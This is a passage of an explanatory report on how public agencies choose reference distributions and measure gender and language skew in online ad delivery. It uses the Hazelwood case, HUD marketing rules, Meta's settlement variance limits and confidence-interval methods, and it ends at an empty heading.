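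### How the verdict changes with the reference

Delivery in the state agency's two original campaigns was 55.0% male for the click campaign and 48.6% male for the conversion campaign. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each of these figures and every reference for which a number exists.

| Reference | Male share | Click campaign | Conversion campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| State population | 50% | 5 too male | 1 too female |
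| People starting a business | about 50% | about 5 too male | about 1 too female |
| US entrepreneurs, counted as people | 55% | even | 6 too female |
| US firms without employees | 56% | 1 too female | 7 too female |
| Google's users (SimilarWeb) | 58% | 3 too female | 9 too female |
| All US firms with a male or female majority owner | 58% | 3 too female | 10 too female |
| US firms with employees | 72% | 17 too female | 24 too female |

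The choice of reference matters far more here than statistical error. The 99% confidence interval for the click campaign's male share was 0.6 percentage points wide, while the references differ by up to 22 points, so running the campaign for longer would not settle whether it was fair.

The reference also determines which of the two campaigns looks better. The midpoint between their male shares is 51.8%, so the conversion campaign is closer to parity if the reference is below that, and the click campaign is closer if it is above. An agency that cared only about parity would therefore reverse its choice of bidding objective if it switched its reference from the population to a count of entrepreneurs.

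These rows should not be given equal weight. The figure for firms with employees describes the wrong businesses, and SimilarWeb's describes people who mostly have no interest in business help. Without those two, the references run from 50% to 58%, and the click campaign's result falls in the upper half of that range. The agency's finding of a skew towards men is sound relative to the state's population, but it would be hard to defend relative to the website's intended users until someone has counted them by gender.

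The San Diego result is more robust. Spanish speakers accounted for about 7% of GetCalFresh's conversions but 23% of adults in poverty, a gap of 16 points. For the gap to disappear, their true share of eligible people would have to be less than a third of that estimate, and the poverty proxy is unlikely to be that far off. Only a reference based on existing behaviour could plausibly be near 7%. If Spanish speakers made very few of the searches, for example, the campaign might have nearly matched their share of searches while missing most of the Spanish speakers who qualified.

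### Problems with the data

Even a well-chosen reference can be wrong if its numbers describe a different place. In the 2018 data published by NWBC, women's share of business ownership ranged from 29.4% in the Ocean City area of New Jersey to 46.3% in the Memphis area. A state agency that used national figures could therefore be off by several percentage points. City figures may not match the agency's territory either. The Memphis area includes parts of Tennessee, Mississippi and Arkansas, so an agency in one of those states would be advertising to only part of it.

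Better local numbers are in special tables that NWBC paid the Census Bureau to produce, available through NWBC's *We cannot measure what we cannot count*. The tables break down firms by state, large metropolitan area and industry. The state table lists only women-owned firms, so an agency would still have to find the male-owned share to avoid the subtraction error. The table for large metropolitan areas lists male-owned, female-owned and equally owned firms. Another table counts owners rather than firms, by age and sex, which is closer to what an advertiser needs.

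Those tables describe 2020, and most references are similarly out of date. The Census Bureau published its 2023 ownership figures in November 2025, after the state agency's 2024 campaigns had run. Koenecke and colleagues used 2018 census data for ads that ran in 2020. For business ownership, a few years seem to make little difference. A more recent private estimate of women's share, reported in Corp! Magazine's *Women-Owned Business Picture Optimistic with Room for Growth*, is 40.6%, less than 2 points above the official 2023 figure. Counting firms rather than people changes the share by about three times as much. Language and poverty may change faster, especially in a county with a lot of migration.

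A more common problem is a source that covers less than its headline suggests. The Oregon Employment Department's *Business Ownership by Gender in Oregon* (2025) reports 91,261 firms in 2022, of which men owned 56% and women 22%. The numbers come from the Annual Business Survey, which covers only firms with paid employees, so 22% is probably far below women's share of all Oregon businesses.

The categories in the reference also have to match those in the delivery data. As the Oregon article notes, the Census Bureau records only male or female. Google has a third label, "unknown", with no census counterpart. Corpus and Koenecke left unknown users out of their skew figure because the agency had an expectation about men and women but none about how many users would be unlabelled or non-binary. They suggest that an agency using the platform's eligible audience as its reference could include unknown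 users, since the reference and delivery data would then have the same labels. Meta's calculation leaves out impressions shown to users of unknown gender.

Language is harder to match because people can use more than one. The 23% for San Diego refers to adults who mainly speak Spanish at home, while GetCalFresh recorded the language people chose for the form. Some applicants who mainly speak Spanish at home will have chosen English. If one in five did, the comparable reference would be about 18%, and the gap would shrink from 16 points to 11. That would still be a large shortfall, but an agency with a result of 19% could wrongly conclude that its ads had reached too few Spanish speakers, when the two figures only defined the group differently.

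Small groups cause trouble because surveys include few of their members. For a group with true share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a sample of 385 people, the margin of error is 5 points for a group that makes up half of the population, as large as the state agency's whole gap. For a group that makes up 5%, the margin is 2.2 points, so the true share could be from about 3% to 7%. An agency could double its spending on such a group from 3% to 6% of the total, or halve it from 6% to 3%, and stay within the range of plausible references.

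Platforms face the same limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a review of Meta's compliance with the settlement, explains that Meta measures each eligible audience from a sample, normally requesting 6,000 users. That is ample for women and men, but some samples were smaller than requested. Meta also leaves out impressions from areas with too few residents to estimate race reliably, and from ads whose audiences are too small for its privacy protections to work. Guidehouse concluded that these omissions did not affect Meta's compliance in the period it reviewed. They could matter more to an agency advertising in a thinly populated county.

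Sometimes the figure an agency needs is unavailable. The 2018 data, for example, had no overall figures for women-owned firms in North Dakota and Rhode Island. An agency in that position can combine several years of data, use data from neighbouring areas or merge small groups into a larger one. Merging gives a steadier reference, but it can hide the group the agency set out to reach. If a county counts everyone who speaks neither English nor Spanish as a single group, it can meet its target through good delivery to Chinese speakers even if no ads reach Vietnamese speakers.

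## Justifying the reference distribution

An agency that can calculate several reference distributions has to explain why it chose one, because anyone who dislikes the result can propose another. US courts and housing regulators have had to defend comparison groups for decades, and some of their arguments also apply to advertising.

### A dispute over which teachers to count

In 1973 the US government sued a suburban St. Louis school district for discriminating against Black teachers. According to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), 15 of the 405 teachers the district hired for the 1972–73 and 1973–74 school years were Black, or 3.7%. The two sides disagreed about what to compare that figure with.

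The trial judge compared the share of teachers who were Black with the share of pupils who were Black, about 2%, and found no problem. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison. The district did not recruit teachers from its pupils, so the right comparison group was qualified teachers in the area where it could recruit.

The remaining question was which area to count. The government counted teachers in both St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis, of whom 15.4% were Black. The district wanted to count the county alone, where the figure was 5.7%. It argued that including the city distorted the comparison because the city's schools were trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black.

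The Court worked out how many Black teachers the district would have hired under each reference if race had played no part. With n hires from a pool in which a share p is Black, the expected number is n × p. Chance alone would typically move the result by about one standard deviation, which is

√(n × p × (1 − p))

The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that race had played no part.

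| Reference | Expected Black hires | Actual Black hires | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county, 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County alone, 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The Court sent the case back to the trial judge without choosing between the two figures. The judge was to find out, among other things, whether the city's policy was already in force when the census counted the teachers, and whether it had drawn away people who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. The Court added that the best reference might lie between the two figures.

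Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the government had already proved its case. A third of the district's new teachers had been living in the city, so he saw no reason to exclude the city from the comparison. Even using the district's own figure, one would expect it to have hired 23 Black teachers, and it had hired 15. Both references showed a shortfall and differed only in how strong the evidence was.

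The Court's formula gives his argument some support. With 15 Black hires out of 405, the gap between actual and expected hires exceeds two standard deviations for any reference figure above about 6%, and three for any above about 8%. The district's statistical defence therefore worked only if the true figure was very close to the lowest one proposed.

### Residents or people who can benefit

The argument for using the resident population is that a public agency acts for everyone in its area and spends everyone's taxes, so every resident has an equal claim to know what it offers without having to show an interest first.

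Many residents have no use for the information, so the general population may be a poor reference for some programmes. In a case about teachers, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted a comparison with a narrower group because teaching requires special qualifications. It noted that it had accepted a comparison with the general population in an earlier case about truck drivers, because many people can drive a truck or could readily learn. Planning a business is more like driving a truck than teaching, so the population is a reasonable reference for people who might start one. It is less suitable for the existing owners whom the state agency's website also served.

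An agency can also equalize shares without helping anyone. The agency's click campaign showed men 55 ads for every 45 it showed women. Showing men 10 fewer would produce parity without informing any more women. Philosophers raise this problem, called the levelling-down objection, against valuing equality for its own sake. An agency can answer that it owes residents equal treatment whatever the totals are, but it would do better to commit to both reaching more women and raising their share.

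Sufficientarians, who hold that justice requires everyone to have enough rather than the same amount, would question using shares at all. Suppose a campaign in San Diego reached 70% of the Spanish speakers in poverty and 90% of everyone else in poverty. Spanish speakers would be 19% of the people reached, short of the 23% benchmark, although most people in both groups would have heard about the benefit. A campaign that reached 5% of each group would match the benchmark but leave 95% of both uninformed. An agency persuaded by this argument would set a minimum reach for each group alongside the target share.

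The case for using the eligible population is that an ad for food benefits does nothing for a household that earns too much to qualify. If only people who can use a programme have a claim to hear about it, matching ad delivery to the whole population could take ads away from them. US housing policy has used similar reasoning. The National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, describes the goal of federal marketing plans as giving people of similar income in the same housing market a similar range of choices, whatever their race, sex or religion. On this view, a landlord is at fault only for differences among people of similar income.

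However, eligibility can perpetuate past unfairness. The Supreme Court took the supply of qualified teachers as given, although it depends partly on who had the chance to train. If the state agency defined its eligible population as people who already own a business, women would be entitled to fewer ads now because they were excluded in the past. Food benefits do not have this problem, because being poorer makes a group more likely to qualify. The eligible population is therefore a safer reference for programmes that relieve a disadvantage than for those that serve people who already have an advantage.

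### Platform users and past applicants

Using the platform's eligible audience as the reference instead isolates the effect of the delivery system. If 58% of the people who could have seen an ad are male and 58% of its impressions go to men, the auction has not skewed delivery toward men or women. This is a sensible standard for a company that is accountable for its own software, as Meta is.

An agency is also accountable for its choice of platform. If older residents seldom use Google, ad delivery could match the makeup of Google's users perfectly and still miss most older residents. Corpus and Koenecke advise advertisers to compare the audiences of different platforms before choosing one, and to consider offline outreach. They cite a health insurance programme in Georgia that missed its enrolment targets after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads. Outside auditors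 suggested working with public libraries and religious organisations instead. An agency that judged itself only against the platform's audience would have no reason to look for such alternatives. An agency can use the eligible audience to diagnose the algorithm, but it needs a reference from outside the platform to judge its outreach as a whole.

Past applicants may seem a better guide, since they have shown that they want the service. The Supreme Court said that reliable figures on who had applied to Hazelwood would be "very relevant". In a separate opinion in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* that also covers the Hazelwood case, Justice White (1977) went further, expressing reservations about the "relative neglect of applicant pool data".

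Applicant figures are good evidence about hiring because they show how an employer treated the people who came forward, but they are much weaker evidence about advertising, which is meant to get people to come forward. In the early 1960s, for example, Hazelwood's recruiters visited predominantly white colleges. They never visited the predominantly Black four-year college in nearby St. Louis, and they interviewed nobody on their one brief visit to Missouri's only other one. A low share of Black applicants in the following years might have reflected those recruiting trips as much as who wanted to teach in Hazelwood. Similarly, an agency that compares this year's delivery with last year's applicants may be mistaking the effects of its old advertising for public demand.

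### Trying to close a gap

A target that matches the population may do little to close an existing gap. In the earlier example, giving women half of all new businesses raised their overall share only from 42% to 43.3%. Someone who thinks the state should repair past exclusion could reasonably call that too slow and ask for more than half of the ads to go to women.

Repairing past exclusion is a better argument for a gap-closing share than the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The priority view is about individuals, and a woman with savings and a lawyer may need the website less than a man with neither. It also gives no reason to stop when women own half of all businesses, if some women are still badly off. An agency that relies on the repair argument should say what exclusion it means and when the extra share will end.

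A gap-closing target can also distort other people's references. St. Louis had a staffing goal for its teachers, so nobody could be sure whether the city belonged in Hazelwood's comparison. Black teachers made up 42% of the city's teaching staff in 1970, and including the city nearly tripled the reference. Similarly, if several state programmes are trying to recruit women who own businesses, each programme's client list will partly reflect the others' targets.

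### Counting every enrolment the same

Some people would use no reference at all. Koenecke and colleagues present this view through a fictional character, Bob, who thinks it is wrong to favour applicants because of the language they speak and fairer to let as many people as possible apply. Another character, Steve, says he does not want preferential treatment either, but he prefers the option closest to 23% because he thinks Spanish speakers are otherwise at a disadvantage.

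Bob's argument gets stronger as the difference in cost grows. In San Diego, recruiting one Spanish speaker cost as much as recruiting three or six English speakers, depending on the bidding method. The English speakers who do not see the ad are poor too. Koenecke and colleagues treat this as the main ethical problem with their work, since showing the ad to one more Spanish speaker may mean that more than one English speaker does not see it.

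Even if every enrolment counts the same, as Bob assumes, his arithmetic should count only enrolments that would not have happened without the ads. Suppose 80% of the English speakers who enrolled through the ads would have applied anyway, but only 20% of the Spanish speakers, because they find it harder to get usable instructions elsewhere. Three English-speaking enrolments then add 0.6 of an extra enrolment, and one Spanish-speaking enrolment adds 0.8. If those three cost as much as that one, spending the money on Spanish speakers is more efficient, even by Bob's standard. At six to one, however, the English-speaking enrolments add 1.2, and Bob is right. These percentages are invented, and Koenecke and colleagues did not measure the real ones, but an agency should have some idea of them if it rejects a reference on efficiency grounds.

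The argument is weaker for the state agency, because a click is not much of a benefit to anyone. Delivery tilted towards men when every click counted equally, but not when every conversion did. Bob's principle does not specify whether to count clicks or conversions.

### Groups "least likely to apply"

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has long asked property owners to justify a comparison group. Rules dating from 1972 require participants in some federal housing programmes to plan special outreach. The National Low Income Housing Coalition says the plans must ensure outreach to all potentially eligible households, especially those least likely to apply.

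To identify those households, owners completing the form for HUD's *Affirmative Fair Housing Marketing (AFHM) Plan* look for groups that are under-represented among the property's residents, on its waiting list or in its census tract, compared with the wider housing market area. HUD checks the tract against the wider area instead of using it as the standard because, in a segregated neighbourhood, a building's tenants could match the tract while both had very few Black residents. Owners can choose a different area but have to explain why in writing.

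This is a good precedent for choosing a wide comparison area and recording the reasons, but a weaker one for setting a numerical target, because the form lists the groups that need more outreach without setting a share of the advertising for each.

In *Rescission of Affirmative Fair Housing Marketing Regulations* (2025), HUD proposed to abolish the rules that set this precedent. It gave three legal reasons: that the rules exceed its powers, violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and would depend on an unconstitutional transfer of power from Congress. It also gave three policy reasons: that owners should be colour-blind, that owners who have not discriminated should not bear the cost, and that HUD's job is to prevent discrimination and not "to equalize statistical outcomes". HUD accepts that some racial groups may receive more information about housing than others as a result.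 Anyone citing the rules should check whether HUD has made the repeal final.

These policy objections vary in force when applied to an agency's own advertising. The objection about cost largely does not apply, because the agency is paying for its own outreach and not imposing a duty on a private owner. Colour-blindness is a direct objection to targeting by race, and people who hold that view may also object to targeting by gender. It has less force against advertising in Spanish, which some people need to read the ad. The objection to equalising outcomes applies more to GetCalFresh, which set a target for submitted applications, than to the state agency, which set a target only for who saw its ads and left residents to decide whether to start a business.

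Texas has moved towards looser rules. In June 2026, the board of the Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs (TDHCA) approved a draft of *10 TAC §10.801, Affirmative Marketing Requirements* (2026) for public comment. Owners covered by the rule would still have to identify the groups least likely to apply, but they would no longer have to compare their property with the market area, as long as they documented their method. This would reduce paperwork but also make it easier for owners to choose a comparison that suits them.

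The state already offers a way around that problem. TDHCA's *MF Affirmative Marketing Tool* is a map that shows owners which groups are least likely to apply at each property. It is a "safe harbor", meaning the regulator accepts its list of groups as compliant. An owner who uses it cannot have tailored the list to suit the results. An advertising agency could get similar protection by asking the state's demographer to supply its reference distribution.

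### Five tests for a reference

These disputes suggest five questions for an agency to answer before it relies on a reference.

1. Is the reference itself a product of the disparity? Existing business owners are a poor standard for a campaign meant to help women into business, just as a segregated census tract is a poor standard for a building inside it.
2. Does it pick out the people with a claim to the information? Hazelwood's pupils were easy to count but had no bearing on who should teach them.
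3. Does the number come from outside the campaign? Past applicants and the campaign's own reports already reflect earlier advertising.
4. Did the agency fix it before seeing the results? Hazelwood argued at trial for an even wider labour market than the government's, then told the Supreme Court to count the county alone. HUD's rules reduce the room for such changes by requiring owners to give notice 90 days before they start marketing.
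5. Does the verdict survive a plausible alternative? The simplest check is to find the reference at which the verdict would change, which in Hazelwood was about 6%, and ask how likely it is that the true figure is on the other side.

An agency should not use a reference derived from the disparity or from its own campaign, because that reference could hide the gap the agency is looking for. It is a less serious problem if the verdict changes under a plausible alternative reference. In that case, the agency can keep its reference but should publish both results. If it chose the reference late, it should say so and explain why it did not choose another.

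### Testing the two targets

| Test | State agency: 50% male | GetCalFresh: 23% Spanish-speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Not a product of the disparity | Passes: counts residents, not owners | Passes: counts people in poverty, not applicants |
| Picks out those with a claim | Partly: better for future owners than for current ones | Mostly: poverty is close to eligibility |
| Comes from outside the campaign | Passes: census | Passes: census |
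| Fixed before the results | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Survives an alternative | Only if the true figure is below about 55% | Yes, unless the true figure is near 7% |

The 23% benchmark is the stronger of the two, although its timing is a weakness, since the researchers chose to study Spanish speakers partly because few of them were applying. But they took the benchmark from a published census figure, and the shortfall is so large that a slightly different benchmark would still show it.

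Corpus and Koenecke present 50/50 as the agency's own aim but do not say when the agency adopted it. The number leaves little room for manipulation, since almost anyone would put the male share of a state's population at about half. But the website served both people starting a business (about 50% male) and existing entrepreneurs (about 55% male), so a fair reference depends on how many of each the website is meant to serve.

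With equal numbers of each, the reference would be 52.5% male. The click campaign would then be 2.5 points too male and the conversion campaign 3.9 points too female, so the click campaign would be fairer. The conversion campaign is fairer only if people starting out make up more than about 64% of the intended users. The agency could probably estimate that share with a short survey on the website, as long as it accounted for how its past ads had affected who visited.

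A 50/50 target for men and women also leaves out users whose gender Google has not labelled. The argument that every resident has an equal claim covers these users too, and Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that they are more likely to be poor or non-binary. An agency that relies on the equal-claim argument should therefore say separately how it intends to reach them.

### A justification to put on file

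Writing the reasons down need not take long. HUD estimated that its marketing plans take about 12,100 hours a year across 5,733 respondents, or roughly two hours each, and an agency can record the essentials in about 100 words. The state agency's note might read:

> For this campaign, we aim to show equal numbers of ads to women and men among users whose gender Google has estimated. This matches the state's adult population in the latest census. We chose population because any resident may start a business. We rejected current business ownership because women's share of it is low, and we do not want to worsen that. The website also serves existing owners, so a fair male share could be as high as 55%. We will report results against both 50% and 55%. We set this target on 1 March, before the campaign began, and will review it after one year.

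A food-benefit service could use the same structure but would need to name its proxy for eligibility and define "Spanish speaker." In either case, a lawyer should read the note before the agency acts on it, because targeting people by group to reach the target may be unlawful even if the target is well reasoned.

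## Measuring the gap between delivery and target

To measure the gap, an agency needs figures for actual delivery to compare with its reference distribution. Corpus and Koenecke report that the state agency had trouble getting these figures because its marketing vendor owned the campaign data, kept no documentation and released figures only in reply to one-off support requests. The agency concluded that it could not audit its ads for skew because it did not own the data. It has since written a data schema, which specifies what to record and in what form, to use with future vendors.

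### Getting the data

According to Google's *About demographic targeting*, anyone with access to a Google Ads account can see results by age, gender, household income and parental status, for the whole account or a single campaign. The simplest contract term is therefore that the agency owns the account and the vendor works inside it. The contract should also require the vendor to save one record for each day, campaign and group, containing:

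- the bidding objective, the budget and any price cap or target
- the group label, with "unknown" as a label of its own
- impressions, clicks, conversions and spending
- reach, where the platform reports it
- any change to the settings that day

Daily records let the agency exclude a campaign's unstable first days and see how much the shares vary over time. The agency also needs the "unknown" rows to tell how many impressions its skew figure leaves out.

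It is better for an agency to own its ad account than to receive a summary of delivery from its vendor. Meta gave Guidehouse, its outside reviewer, one row for each housing ad, with impressions already totaled by group. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results and matched them exactly, but as Imana and colleagues point out, it had little way to check the impression counts themselves. An agency that relies on its vendor's spreadsheet has the same problem.

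### Choosing what to count

Imana and colleagues criticise Meta's settlement for counting impressions. In their example, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each account for 100 impressions, so delivery looks even, but 99% of the people reached are men.

Real campaigns are less extreme, but the choice can still change the verdict. In this invented campaign, the reference is 50% male:

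| What the agency counts | Men | Women | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5,000 | 4,000 | 56% |
| Impressions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Clicks | 500 | 400 | 56% |
| Spending | $750 | $700 | 52% |
| Conversions | 100 | 120 | 45% |

The agency could accurately describe this campaign as skewed towards men, balanced, or skewed towards women, depending on which row it used. As with the reference distribution, it should choose the row that matches its stated aim before it sees the results.

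The state agency wanted women and men to hear about its website equally, so reach, the number of people who see the ad, is the best measure. Impressions count repeat views, so one person who sees an ad ten times is counted ten times. Corpus and Koenecke used impressions, which are a reasonable substitute if the women and men reached each see the ad about equally often. Reach is also imperfect, because platforms count accounts, and some people have more than one.

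Spending is a poor measure of who saw an ad on Google Search. Google attributes the cost to the groups that clicked, so people who saw the ad without clicking add nothing to their group's total. Spending is still useful for working out what each group costs to reach.

Conversions are a suitable measure for an advertiser that cares about who takes part, as GetCalFresh did. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) sought a representative group of voters in two North Carolina cities where residents vote on which public projects to fund. They counted completed ballots and surveys, since a city gains little from showing its ads evenly if one group does most of the voting.

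Conversion counts mix delivery with response. If few Spanish speakers apply, they may not have seen the ad, or they may have seen it and given up on the form. An agency that sets its target for conversions should also record impressions, so that it knows which problem to fix.

### The skew ratio and its interval

Corpus and Koenecke's skew ratio for gender is

male share = male impressions / (male impressions + female impressions)

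The same formula works for clicks, spending or any other count. For a trait with more than two groups, the denominator is the total across all of them.

A short campaign can produce an uneven share by chance, so the ratio needs a confidence interval. Corpus and Koenecke use 99% intervals with the Agresti–Coull correction, which adds a few imaginary impressions, half of them male, to make the interval more reliable in small samples. If x of n labelled impressions went to men,

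n′ = n + z²

p′ = (x + z²/2) / n′

interval = p′ ± z × √(p′ × (1 − p′) / n′)

where z is 2.576 for a 99% interval. If men received 550 of 1,000 impressions, the interval runs from 50.9% to 59.0%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If they received 275 of 500, the share is the same but the interval runs from 49.2% to 60.6%, and an even split remains plausible.

Corpus and Koenecke treat delivery as even whenever the interval includes 50%. Small campaigns pass this test more easily because less data means a wider interval. The campaign with 500 impressions would count as even, although its true male share could be as high as 60%. An interval that includes the target means only that the agency has not found a skew.

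If the reference comes from a survey, it also has a margin of error. When the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so margins of 3 points on delivery and 4 points on the reference give a margin of 5 points on the gap.

### Repeat impressions

The formula assumes that impressions are independent, like coin tosses. But if one woman sees the ad five times, all five impressions count as female, and the last four add no information about how Google chooses between women and men, so the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

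The correction depends on how unevenly the repeats fall. If person i sees the ad m_i times, the interval should be wider by the square root of

(sum of m_i²) / (sum of m_i)

When everyone sees the ad three times, the factor is 3 and the interval is 1.7 times as wide. A few heavy users can widen it much more. If 90 people see the ad once and 10 people see it 12 times, the average is only 2.1 views per person, but the factor is 1,530 / 210, or 7.3, and the interval is 2.7 times as wide.

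The state agency's click campaign delivered about 55% of its impressions to men. Showing the ad repeatedly to the same people makes the estimate less certain, but not plausibly by enough to overturn the finding of a male skew. The published interval is 0.6 points wide, roughly what the standard formula for a proportion gives for 150,000 impressions, each shown to a different person. Repetition would have to multiply the variance by nearly 300 before the interval included 50%.

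The conversion campaign's delivery, by contrast, was 48.6% male, and this slight lean towards women may be due to chance. A factor of about 7 would bring 50% inside the campaign's interval, and the example with ten heavy users reaches that. Chance would fit the week-to-week swings that Corpus and Koenecke saw.

An agency seldom knows how often each person saw its ad, but it can get a more cautious interval by calculating the male share for each week separately. With s as the standard deviation of the weekly shares and w as the number of weeks, the interval is

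average weekly share ± t × s / √w

where t is about 2.75 for a 99% interval over 31 weeks. By this method, the conversion campaign's interval would include 50% if its weekly shares had a standard deviation of 3 points or more. For the click campaign, it would take more than 10 points. The method also allows for other things that make impressions within a week resemble one another, such as a rival's advertising campaign.

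### How large a gap matters

With enough impressions, even a trivial gap becomes statistically clear. An agency also has to decide how large a gap it is willing to accept. Meta's settlement is a useful example because it set numerical limits, using a measure it called variance:

variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |reference share − actual share|)

Variance here means roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for delivery to match the reference, not the variance of ordinary statistics. If the reference is 50% male and delivery is 40% male, the differences are 10 points for men and 10 for women. Halving their sum avoids counting each misplaced impression twice and gives a variance of 10%.

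For two groups, the variance is the gap in either group's share. It is more useful when there are more than two groups. If the reference shares are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the actual shares are 66%, 18%, 10% and 6%, the absolute differences add up to 14 points. The variance is half that total, or 7%.

The settlement required Meta to keep the variance for sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and to 5% or less in 84.5% of them. For estimated race, the targets were 81.0% and 61.0%, respectively. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on these targets. The lower targets for race probably reflect what Meta could achieve, since it is hard to see why a racial gap would do less harm than a gap between men and women.

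Separate, lower targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions. Chance is one good reason to set them lower. If each impression is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, an ad's variance will exceed 5% about 8% of the time after 300 impressions, but only about 0.2% of the time after 1,000.

The state agency's click campaign had a variance of about 5.1% against its 50/50 reference, with an interval from 4.8% to 5.4%. Its delivery was certainly uneven, but the variance was borderline under the stricter threshold and well within the looser one. The conversion campaign's variance was 1.4%, well within both. An agency with a 5% tolerance could reasonably leave the conversion campaign alone, even if its lean towards women were real.

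It is better to compare the whole interval with the tolerance than to check whether the interval includes the target. Delivery is close enough if the whole interval falls within the tolerance, and the gap is worth correcting if the whole interval falls outside it. If the interval straddles the limit, as the click campaign's does, the agency can collect more data or decide that a result so near the limit does not justify a costly correction.

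The variance measure protects small groups poorly. A group that makes up 5% of the reference could receive no impressions, and the variance would still be only 5%. An agency should therefore also divide each group's actual share by its reference share. Spanish speakers' share of GetCalFresh's conversions was 16 points below the benchmark, but the ratio is more informative because it shows that they had only 30% of their benchmark share.

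The measure also ignores direction, so a 5% lean towards men and a 5% lean towards women get the same score. An agency with several campaigns should also record each gap with its sign. If every campaign leans the same way, small gaps that each pass the test can add up to a large number of missed people.

### Users without a label

The figures so far leave out unknown users. Google takes some demographic labels from the account settings of signed-in users, gets some from other websites, and estimates others from online activity. Search engines tend to have more unknown users than social networks because more people use them without signing in.

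Unknown users are unlikely to be a random sample, because they tend to have a small online footprint and are more likely to be poor or non-binary. An agency should report their share of impressions next to the skew ratio.

The most cautious approach is to work out what the male share would be if every unknown user were female, and then if every one were male. With s as the male share of labelled impressions and u as the unknown share of all impressions,

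lowest possible male share = s × (1 − u)

highest possible male share = s × (1 − u) + u

If the user's gender is unknown for 30% of impressions and 55% of the rest go to men, the true male share lies between 38.5% and 68.5%. More data will not narrow this range, because its width equals the unknown share. When men receive 55% of the labelled impressions, the range includes 50% once the unknown share exceeds about 9%.

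Those extremes are very unlikely, so it helps to calculate what share of the unknown users would have to be male for delivery to be even. In this example, the share is 38%. An agency that finds that implausible can conclude that its ads leaned towards men. If only 10% of impressions were unknown, the share would have to be 5%, which is hardly credible.

Corpus and Koenecke used simulation to test several assumptions about the impressions of unknown gender. For each assumption, they randomly assigned these impressions to Google's two gender categories and recalculated the overall male share, repeating this 1,000 times. The table lists the assumptions for the click campaign, and its last column applies them to the example above, not to the agency's own data.

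| Assumption about unknown users | Their male share | Overall male share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50% | 53.5% |
| Same as labelled users | 55% | 55% |
| Same as SimilarWeb's estimate for Google's users | 58% | 55.9% |

A fourth version also centred on the labelled users' share but drew from a normal distribution. The first two assumptions gave results close to the original estimates, while the SimilarWeb figure increased the skew towards men. The researchers conclude that the skew ratio is a good guide to the direction of the skew despite the missing labels.

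That conclusion depends more on the assumptions than on the simulation. None of the models for the click campaign centred on a mostly female group of unknown users. Mixing a labelled group that is 55% male with an unknown group that is at least 50% male always gives a male majority, so these assumptions could hardly have reversed the finding. The 1,000 repetitions add little, because random variation nearly averages out over thousands of impressions. A fuller test would include an unknown group that is 40% male, which in the example gives an overall male share of 50.5%.

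The researchers also tried assuming that the overall male share was exactly 50% or 58% and solving for the male share among users of unknown gender. As they acknowledge, the result simply reflects the overall share they assumed.

Missing labels are less of a problem on Meta, which takes sex from users' own profiles. Guidehouse tested the effect of missing information by finding ads whose total impressions differed by more than 20% between Meta's count by sex and its count by estimated race. When it assumed that all of these ads had failed both thresholds, the share of ads within the limits fell by less than one percentage point. But the test could miss ads with many unlabelled users, because the two totals still match if the same users lack both labels.

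### Users with the wrong label

Some labels are also wrong. Suppose Google identifies men and women correctly 80% of the time, and an ad's true audience is 60% male. Google will label 80% of the men and 20% of the women as male, so the reported male share is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

A 60/40 split therefore appears as 56/44. When the accuracy a is the same for men and women, every gap from 50% is multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 0.6 here. Dividing the measured gap by this factor recovers the true gap. At 80% accuracy, the state agency's 55% would mean a true male share of about 58%.

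Unequal accuracy can create a skew that does not exist. If Google correctly labels 90% of men but only 80% of women, a perfectly even audience will appear to be 55% male:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

This is the figure the state agency saw, so wrong labels alone could in principle explain its result. But they are a poor explanation for the difference between its two campaigns. If the same error rates applied to the conversion campaign, its reported 48.6% would mean a true male share of about 41%. Switching the bidding objective would still have changed who saw the ads, by more than the reported figures suggest.

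There is some reason to suspect errors of this kind. Google explains its labels with the example of Sarah, who visits gardening sites with mostly female readers. When she is signed out, Google could add her browser to its "female" category. By the same logic, Google could label a woman male if she spends much of her time on sites read mostly by men. If business sites have mostly male readers, the error would be more common among the women the state agency wanted to reach. The example may not fully apply to Search, because Google says it relies mainly on activity on its own services for ads on its own sites.

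#### How accurate the labels are

Platforms do not publish accuracy figures, and Corpus and Koenecke report that outside audits have reached conflicting results. Advertisers can check by surveying the people who respond to an ad. In Durham, North Carolina, Gelauff and colleagues aimed Facebook ads at people Facebook associated with African American culture. They used a tag in each ad's link to record which campaign a voter came from, and asked about race in a survey after voting. Among survey respondents from this campaign, 21% were Black, compared with 37% of the city's population.

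When the researchers instead uploaded a list of Black residents from the voter register, the share rose to 69%. Similar lists for three age groups in Durham were between 91% and 100% accurate. The Facebook category is old and measured interest in a culture, not race. The survey also covered only people who voted, so a low share could partly reflect who chose to take part. Even so, an advertiser that treated the category as a measure of race would have been badly misled.

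*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examined Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. The researchers applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters, whose race the state records, and labelled people as Black or white when the estimated probability passed 50%, the threshold Meta uses. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white, and of those labelled white, 14% were Black. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the 47% figure to 38% but left more people without a label.

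#### What label errors do to an audit

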